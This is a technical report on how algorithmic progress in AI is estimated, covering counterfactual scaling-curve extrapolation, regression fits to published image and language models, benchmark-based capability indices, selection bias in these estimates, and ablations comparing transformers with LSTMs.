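Published estimates sometimes extrapolate to much more than 50 times the compute used in the experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes experiments on LSTMs, the standard networks for language before the Transformer. Those experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the paper draws conclusions about efficiency at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI takes its results seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic, and would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute.

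Some old software could not have used the extra compute. Patel and Han argue that newer model designs contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters grow, the signals that tell each parameter how to change can explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth can run out, and training can become impractically slow. A curve fitted to small runs does not capture these problems. If the analyst takes the old software as it was, its curve stops where training breaks down. If the analyst assumes that somebody would have fixed the problem, the fix counts as part of the old software, and the estimated gain leaves out some of the most useful work of the period.

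Hardware raises a similar problem. FlashAttention, one of the improvements on Patel and Han's list, makes better use of a chip's memory but does not reduce the number of operations. Measuring gains in FLOP therefore leaves it out, although training on long texts would be much harder without it. This omission is acceptable if effective compute is only a unit of progress, since one can imagine a machine with unlimited memory, but it is serious if the question is whether a developer in 2019 could have built the later model with enough money.

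#### Enough text

A larger run also needs more text. The best use of 10^26 FLOP is a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, by the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Patel and Han used a 2019 collection of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It has only about 9 billion tokens, so the imaginary developer would need 2,000 times as much text.

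Hernandez and Brown's definition allows extra data, but there may never have been 2,000 times as many pages that passed that filter. The developer could loosen the filter, but that would change the software. Repeating the text instead would change the curve. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied repetition in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. Their loss formula adds a term for overfitting, which is zero for a single pass through the text and grows with each repetition. They found that, on a fixed amount of text, earlier recipes get worse with more compute once the text is repeated enough times. The old curve then turns upward, and there may be too little text to reach the later model's loss.

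#### Retuning without improvement

Vegesna and colleagues also found that loss keeps falling on a fixed body of text if the developer adjusts the training settings and combines several models. One of these settings is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Larger models trained on repeated text need much more of it. Raising weight decay could count as tuning, because the technique is old, or as a discovery, because the researchers had to work out a rule for how much to raise it. With this rule, the old software's loss curve may keep falling where it would otherwise turn upward.

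The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that retuning is usually a small problem. It argues that developers have always kept their settings close to the best values, except for the split between parameters and training text, which the Chinchilla study corrected in 2022. If that is right, the analyst's only major retuning decision is whether to apply this correction, and the report can give the gain both ways. The argument seems less safe for extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, because settings that were close to the best for the models of the time may not be close for a model a million times larger.

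A developer who scaled up the old software would have learned from doing so. Epoch AI points out that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, and that researchers had to scale up to see whether these methods worked. The calculation excludes this kind of learning, so it overestimates the compute a capable team of the time would have needed in practice.

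#### The later model's compute

In the last step, the analyst divides by the compute the later developer used, which may be more than the later software required. According to Patel and Han, frontier models train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. Developers do this on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run. By the 2022 formula, a model with 100 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters uses about five times the training compute needed to reach its loss. If the old curve assumes the best ratio and the later model departs from it this far, the measured gain is too low by a factor of about five.

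Distillation has the opposite effect. A model that learned from a larger one can have a low loss for its own compute, so the gain looks very large if the analyst leaves out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute partly fails in this case, because distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute but doesn't give access to a higher one.

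### Capabilities that old software could not reach

The formula has no solution if the later model's loss is at or below the old software's irreducible loss. The old curve never reaches that loss at any amount of compute, so the counterfactual gain is infinite. The irreducible loss should depend only on how predictable the text is, and so be the same for all software, but the fitted value also includes whatever the network could not learn, so it can be higher for old software than for new. A poor fit can also make it too high, as with the refitted curve above. An infinite gain from a long extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that the capability was out of reach.

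LSTMs are a more convincing case because they have a known weakness in how they use text. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, cite measurements from 2020 showing that an LSTM's loss stops improving after about a hundred tokens of preceding text. A Transformer's loss keeps improving well beyond a thousand. The compute gain may still be finite for average loss, because a larger LSTM can make better predictions from the nearby words. But more compute might never help an LSTM with a question whose answer appears five pages earlier. The measurements come from small networks, though, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to find out whether size would let it benefit from more preceding text.

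In other cases the ratio is undefined. AlexNet takes a picture and picks one of 1,000 labels. It has no way to produce a translation, so it has no scaling curve to extend for that task. Adding parts to the network until it could write text would make it different software from that of 2012.

When the old software can't reach the later capability, or its curve is too uncertain, an analyst can still report a lower bound. If the curve is reliable up to 10^25 FLOP and the old software's capability at that point is still below that of a later model that used 10^24 FLOP, the gain is more than a factor of 10.

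People have disagreed about whether a new paradigm, meaning a very different way of building AI, counts as growth in effective compute. Some say it does by definition, because capabilities have gone up and effective compute is the amount of compute the old methods would need to match them, even if that amount is infinite. Others agree that the growth is enormous when measured in compute used with the old methods, but point out that it can be small when measured in compute used with the new ones.

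Suppose that in the new paradigm each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. An advance that equals a 10^10-fold increase in compute today then equals only 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, in the new paradigm. A hundredfold gain in efficiency within the new paradigm would equal about a 10^20-fold increase in compute today.

Both figures can be correct. The retrospective measure is larger because its unit is the software of the earlier date. It shows how far AI has moved beyond what the old methods could do, but it predicts future progress poorly. Developers who have just made a 10^10-fold advance by changing paradigms have no particular reason to expect another from the same amount of research. To extrapolate, a forecaster would do better to start a new series with the new software as the unit.

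### Data that would let outsiders check

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data behind their efficiency estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, supports this request with a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed amount of compute. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. To check a counterfactual gain, an outsider would need:

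- the parameters, training tokens, compute and loss of each run behind the old curve, including runs that failed, so that others can refit E and γ;
- the later model's loss on the same test text, divided into tokens in the same way, since loss per token depends on how long the tokens are;
- the later model's training compute, with a statement of whether it includes post-training and any larger model it learned from;
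- a list of the settings that the company retuned as it scaled up the old software;
- at least one test of the curve, in which the company predicts the loss of a large run from much smaller ones and then reports the actual loss.

The last item would be especially useful, and it may take a company little work. A developer that fitted a scaling curve before training its 2025 flagship model already knows how well the curve predicted the result.

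Very little of this is public. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 plot loss against time, not compute, so they supply at most the second item. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) partly supplies the third by citing Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. An upper limit on the later model's compute gives a lower limit on the gain. If the old software would have needed 10^27 FLOP to match one of these models, the gain was at least tenfold. But a commenter on the post points out that the statement covers only most of the models, and the strongest ones may have used more.

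Companies hesitate to publish because the same data would help their competitors. Pachocki acknowledged this concern when OpenAI released its loss record, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

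A company could reveal less by publishing the curve in relative units, with each amount of compute given as a multiple of what the old model used. That is enough to calculate the gain, because the gain is a ratio. The company could also let independent evaluators see the full data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. It doesn't include scaling curves for old software, but Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. With that access, the evaluators could refit the old curve and publish the gain with its range of uncertainty.

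## How are rates estimated statistically from many published models?

Outsiders don't have the companies' scaling curves, but they do have hundreds of published models. Each has a release date and some measure of capability, and for many of them the developer has reported enough to work out the training compute. An analyst can fit a single formula to all of these models at once, with one term for compute and one for the date. In its simplest form it is:

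capability = k × ln(C) + g × t + constant

C is the training compute, t is the date in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with compute at a fixed date, and g measures how much it rises per year at fixed compute. If a year passes and capability stays the same, ln(C) must fall by g/k, so:

yearly gain = e^(g/k)

The estimates below are all versions of this ratio. It gives the same rate at every level of capability, so the catch-up gain and the counterfactual gain are equal by assumption. It is also very sensitive to k. If the true k is half the value the analyst uses, an estimated gain of 3-fold a year should be 9-fold.

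### A formula for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to roughly a hundred published image classifiers. They wanted a rate that, unlike Hernandez and Brown's, did not depend on one chosen accuracy. In their data, the compute needed to label 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The hardest targets give extreme rates because early designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach them. Fitting one formula to all the models has the effect of averaging over these targets, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out, but it requires a lot of data and an assumed shape for the scaling curve.

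Erdil and Besiroglu's formula treats accuracy as the product of two parts, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula gives it an accuracy of 61%, close to the actual 63%. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

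Each year of software progress adds 0.159 to c, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln(2), or 0.107, so a year of progress equals about one and a half doublings of compute. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of their data. Effective compute doubled every 8.95 months on average, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is about a 2.5-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. The date coefficient for data, 0.019, was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the progress came from using compute better.

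Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is inside this interval but far from its centre. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference. First, AlexNet's accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown used as their target, is easy to reach. Second, Hernandez and Brown retrained networks with modern code, so all of them benefit from the same improvements in low-level software libraries, and the comparison may leave those improvements out. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded retrained networks and took results and compute from the original publications. The easy target can't explain the whole difference, because Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time at 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, is 7.7 months.

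There was little data for a formula with this many coefficients. Quite different sets of values fitted the data almost equally well, so the researchers had to add a penalty on large coefficients to rule out unrealistic values.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement came from software and how much from more compute and data. The answer depends on which change is added first. Suppose an earlier classifier has 60% accuracy and a later one has 80%. The formula predicts 70% for the old software with the new compute, and 75% for the new software with the old compute. Adding the new compute first attributes 10 points to compute and 10 to software, while adding the new software first attributes 15 points to software and 5 to compute.

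Shapley values, a tool from game theory, settle this by averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, software gets 12.5 points and compute gets 7.5. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

By this method, software accounts for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and more compute for the remaining 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger classifier from 2022, the shares are 42% for software, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, sums up the whole period as roughly 45% software, 45% compute and 10% data. These shares do not translate directly into a rate of software improvement, because software's share falls when developers increase compute faster, even if software improves at the same pace.

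### From images to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to text. They started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They assumed that better software acts like having more parameters and more training text, and that the advantage grows exponentially with time. With t as the number of years since a reference date, a model has these effective parameters and effective data:

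N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

The growth rates g_N and g_D are unknown. Replacing N and D in the loss formula with their effective versions gives:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × t), where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D

A fit to published models estimates α, β, a and b, and division then recovers the growth rates, since g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Anything that grows at a rate g doubles in ln(2)/g years, so the doubling times are:

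T_N = ln(2) × α/a

T_D = ln(2) × β/b

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Multiplying the two exponentials adds their growth rates, and the doubling time for effective compute is therefore:

T_C = ln(2) / (g_N + g_D) = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for instance, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

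#### The data and the choice of formula

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 themselves. About 231 had the loss on a standard test text, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the formula requires. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are collections of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. In the main analysis, the researchers kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers with many models would not dominate. The models date from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate predates reasoning models. It also leaves out post-training.

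The researchers compared 15 versions of the formula, which differ, for example, in whether software progress affects parameters, data or both, and whether each test text has its own constants. They combined each version with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, giving 90 specifications. They chose between these using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss and repeated this for every model.

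The version they preferred has separate values of A and B for each test text, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. Its mean squared error was 0.0486, almost the same as the 0.0485 of the best version, which has two more coefficients. Formulas without software progress had errors of 0.063 or more. Including the date therefore reduces the error by about a quarter, but a model's size and training data already predict most of its loss.

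#### The result

The median doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

The published coefficients nearly reproduce this result. The central estimates are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Effective parameters then grow at 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year, and effective data at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. These rates add up to 0.96 a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.7 months.

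Almost all of the progress seems to come from data, but the evidence for that split is weak. Neither a nor b is statistically different from zero on its own. Resamples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Ho, the study's first author, has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure can move most of the gain from data to parameters.

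The combined rate also depends on choices that the interval doesn't account for. When the researchers pooled the ten best specifications, the median barely changed, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The lower end corresponds to a 256-fold gain per year. When they counted repeated passes through the training text as extra data, the estimate was 3.5 months if they dropped models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months if they assumed a single pass for those models. As a check, they also directly compared three well-known models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The compute requirement halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model.

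Differences in testing add noise to the estimate. In this fit, a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some quirks in how WikiText-103 splits words lowers perplexity by about as much, and switching one pre-GPT-2 network from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30%. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes mostly happen once or act at random, so they shouldn't produce a steady trend over eleven years. That seems reasonable for the long-run average, but the noise makes the estimate a poor guide to any particular year.

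Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that software progress was equivalent to a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. No pair of models in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold estimate depends on assuming that yearly gains multiply.

Ho and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of one innovation, the Transformer. This gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the innovation's effect without using it. The median estimate was 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3-fold to 46-fold. The median is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

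### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of current models, and developers often don't publish it. Benchmark scores are easier to find, but each benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of models.

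The method gives each AI model a capability M and each benchmark a difficulty H and a slope s, and predicts the score as:

score = σ(s × (M − H))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Examiners use a similar method, item response theory, to compare students who answered different questions.

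The benchmarks are connected through the models they have in common. If models A and B were scored on an easy test, and B and C on a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, and so how A compares with C. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Since only differences in capability matter, they had to fix the scale by hand, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

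Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of these numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI in September 2026, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, which a single overall score doesn't show.

The capability scores use no information about dates or compute, so any trend in them comes from the benchmark results. Between 2023 and 2025 the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To find how much of this came from software, the researchers assumed a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of compute:

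M = k × ln(C) + q

The term q stands for the quality of a model's software. They estimated the yearly gain in three steps.

1. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share the same training recipe and differ in size, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute. The average was k = 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.
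2. They used this k to calculate q for each model, and found that q rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. They left out models known to be distilled.
3. They converted the rise into compute. The gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

The first step is the weakest because each of the three families has only four models. The original LLaMA family gives k = 0.18 and a 5-fold yearly gain, LLaMA 2 gives 0.20 and 4-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

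The estimate also depends on which models represent the software of a given date. The 6-fold figure is based on the most capable models, which may rank highest because they used a lot of compute. Using the models with the highest q instead gives a gain of 9-fold a year, with a range from 3-fold to 40-fold.

### Bigger or later?

Newer models also tend to be bigger. If every developer had increased compute by exactly the same factor each year, researchers could measure how fast capability rose, but no statistical method could separate the effect of compute from the effect of software. In practice, developers release small models as well as large ones, but compute often still varies too little to separate the two effects precisely.

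The estimated rate of software progress is sensitive to k, the capability gained for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute. As a rough calculation, if frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, dividing that factor by 5 gives the yearly growth due to software.

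| k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Part due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 98-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.168 | 26-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.22 | 12-fold | 2.4-fold |

The first two values of k come from LLaMA 3.1 and from the average of the three families. The third comes from the Rosetta Stone paper's plot of capability against compute for all its models together, ignoring their dates. That approach attributes some of the gains from better software to compute, so k comes out too high and the estimated gain too low, at 2.7-fold a year. The paper's regression on both compute and date gives a gain of 20-fold a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. Estimates from the same dataset therefore range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, depending on how the analyst estimates the slope k.

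The best of these approaches uses families with a shared recipe, because the date doesn't matter within a family. It would be more convincing with twenty families than with three. Errors in outsiders' compute figures would still affect the result, because they change both k and q.

Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty with earlier models because, they note, developers usually introduced better software and larger training runs together. When they tried a formula with total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data, it gave doubling times of 1 to 5 months and predicted the models left out of the fit very badly. They rejected it partly because it treats a tiny network trained on an enormous amount of text as equal to a balanced model with the same compute.

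The formulas also assume that software improves at a steady pace. Ho and colleagues tested this by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. They found a pronounced difference only for a cutoff at the start of 2017, and their data were too noisy to rule out smaller changes. In the benchmark data, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That progress reflects both compute and software, and the detection method often gives false positives in simulated data. If software progress did speed up, an average rate over 2023 to 2025 is too low for the end of that period.

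### Equal software for every developer

The date terms in these formulas imply that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But some companies are ahead of others, and companies are usually ahead of universities. These differences would only add noise to the estimates if the quality of a developer's software were unrelated to how much compute or data it used. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related, because developers decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

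The quality of a company's algorithms could be positively or negatively correlated with how much data or compute it uses. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms. The formula then attributes the gains from better algorithms to data, so it overestimates the benefit of data and underestimates the rate of software progress. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms may lead the market without a giant training run, while a rival with worse algorithms compensates with scale. The formula then underestimates the benefit of scale and overestimates software progress. Whitfill proves, for a simplified formula with only a data term, that the direction of the error depends on the sign of this correlation.

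He also simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes of Ho and colleagues' models, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on the assumed variation between developers, which nobody has measured.

Whitfill suggests, from a separate comparison, that growth could be overstated ninefold. In experiments where all the models use the same software, the data exponent β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is the date coefficient divided by β, so using 0.37 would make the rate about nine times smaller. The reduction applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple, so a gain of 2.7-fold a year would become about 1.12-fold, and the halving time would go from 8.4 months to more than six years.

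Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine is probably too high. The experimental formula includes an irreducible loss, E, which Ho and colleagues' main formula sets to zero. Without E, a formula can match a flattening curve only by using smaller exponents. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 2.58, and 1% more data lowers it by about 0.06%. A formula with two terms of similar size and no E needs an exponent of about 0.12 to give the same slope, compared with a β of 0.28 in the 2022 formula. Leaving out E has little effect on the estimated rate, because it shrinks the date coefficient and the exponent together. But it explains a drop in the exponent only to about 0.12, not to 0.04, so the growth rate could still be biased by perhaps threefold.

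Ho and colleagues tried a version of their formula with an irreducible loss, E. The doubling time was 8.8 months and the exponents barely changed. But the fitted E for WikiText-103 was zero, so this check does not resolve the question.

The Rosetta Stone method avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because the models in one LLaMA family have the same developer and software. Selection can still affect which models reach the frontier. Whitfill prefers experiments that vary compute and software independently, or cases where something unrelated to software quality changed how much compute a developer used.

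Ho answered the criticism in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. He agreed that the assumption of equal software is clearly false and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that software improves several-fold a year, because different methods and comparisons of individual pairs of models give similar rates. Most of the methods rely on the same public record of models, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If developers with better software tend to use less compute, many of the direct comparisons would also overstate the gains.

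### The published estimates side by side

The table below converts halving times to yearly gains. For comparison, it includes Hernandez and Brown's experiment and Scher's December 2025 analysis of the models that used the least compute at each capability level, neither of which fits one formula to all the models.

| Estimate | Models from | Measure of capability | Gain per year | Interval or range |
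|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) |
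| Rosetta Stone, LLaMA families | 2023–2025 | Capability score behind the ECI | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Rosetta Stone, single regression | 2023–2025 | Capability score behind the ECI | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | Judgement | General capability, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also estimates a rate of about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

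The intervals differ in what they cover. A 95% interval from one regression covers random error if the formula is right, but not the chance that the formula is wrong. The single regression in the Rosetta Stone study gives a narrower range than the LLaMA method, but the study's researchers trust the regression less. The interval from Ho and colleagues has changed since publication and, with updated data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, although the central estimate is still about 3-fold.

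The estimates from recent benchmark scores are mostly higher than the older estimates. Software may have started to improve faster, or benchmark scores may rise more easily than loss falls. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, because Ho and colleagues' loss data stop in 2023 and the main benchmark datasets start that year. An estimate based on the loss of models from 2023 to 2026 would help.

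Ho's guess of 10-fold a year is higher than his 2024 result, partly because it is meant to include post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. He accepts that models tuned to do well on benchmarks may inflate the estimate, but thinks the effect is modest. He says his guess might change from one day to the next. Over three years, the lower end of his interval compounds to an 8-fold gain and the upper end to a 125,000-fold gain.

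## Why does the answer change with the scale of compute?

Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to published language models, assuming that a year of software progress saves the same share of compute at every scale. But if the new software's scaling curve is steeper than the old one's, the share saved starts small and grows with model size.

### Two curves with different slopes

Let L stand for the loss above the irreducible loss, and give each generation of software its own power law:

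old software: L = a × C^(−α)

new software: L = b × C^(−β)

The constants a and b set the height of each curve. The exponents α and β, which here belong to compute and not to parameters and data, set how fast the loss falls. Suppose a developer trains the new software with compute C. To reach the same loss, the old software needs an amount C_old that satisfies:

a × C_old^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the gain:

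gain = C_old / C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is 20% larger than α, the gain grows as C^0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, with no change to the software.

The catch-up gain and the counterfactual gain now differ. In this example, β/α = 1.2 and the two curves cross at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier developer used the old software to train a model with 10^22 FLOP, and a later developer used the new software to train one with 10^26 FLOP.

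| Level of capability | Old software needs | New software needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the curves cross | 10^16 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 1 |
| That of the earlier model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10 (catch-up gain) |
| That of the later model | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 100 (counterfactual gain) |

If five years separate the two models, software improved 1.6-fold a year by the first measure and 2.5-fold a year by the second. The later developer used 10^5 times as much compute as matching the earlier model required, so the total gain by the second measure is (10^5)^0.2 = 10 times the gain by the first. Below 10^16 FLOP, the new software is worse than the old, so a researcher who tested it only on very small models would reject it.

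### Testing one improvement at a time

Most of the evidence that real improvements behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' trend by adding up the contributions of individual inventions.

They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each one, they replaced one modern component with its older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

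| Newer component | What it changes | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that the network's units apply to their inputs | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for updating parameters | 1.67-fold |
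| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the updates changes during training | Under 1.05-fold |

None of these saves even half the compute, and together they save less than their separate gains imply. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, encoding, normalisation and schedule. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The researchers compare measuring each gain separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

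The size of this shortfall depends on the method. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

For improvements that are hard to test on tiny models, the researchers used other people's estimates. The estimated compute savings were at most 3-fold for better training text, 1.68-fold for better ways to split text into tokens, and 2-fold for mixture of experts, a design that splits the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. At this scale the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. These four factors multiply to about 80-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

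### LSTMs against transformers

The researchers then looked for improvements that matter more at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, and tuned both families' learning rates in the same way. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted power laws to the best results above 10^16 FLOP.

The curves for the modern and retro transformers had nearly the same slope, so the changes between them save about the same share of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's curve was flatter. At a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible loss, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a loss of 2.5 above it, which a transformer reaches with roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. (The paper's first version gave 6.3 and 26.) The gap therefore more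 than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Based on the fitted curves, it is about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Just turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More tuning at every size might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or alter how it changes with scale.

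The experiment also favoured the LSTM because the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, too short to expose an LSTM's difficulty using distant text. With longer sequences, the transformer's advantage would probably be larger.

### Splitting compute between parameters and text

The second scale-dependent improvement is a better split of compute between parameters and training text, which requires no new network design. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate.

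Gundlach and colleagues assumed the 2022 formula was correct and calculated the loss for a developer who followed the 2020 advice. They did not test the result with training runs. The two rules give similar results in the range of compute that Kaplan and colleagues had studied but diverge beyond it, and by 2023 the 2022 rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The paper's first version estimates a nearly 10-fold reduction in compute at the compute levels of 2025, around 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher used more compute than that, but by the 2022 formula it used only about four times as much as it needed. Its developers seem to have stayed closer to the best split than the calculation assumes.

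### The total for 2023

Extended to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the pieces add up as follows.

| Improvement | Gain over an LSTM | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
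| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

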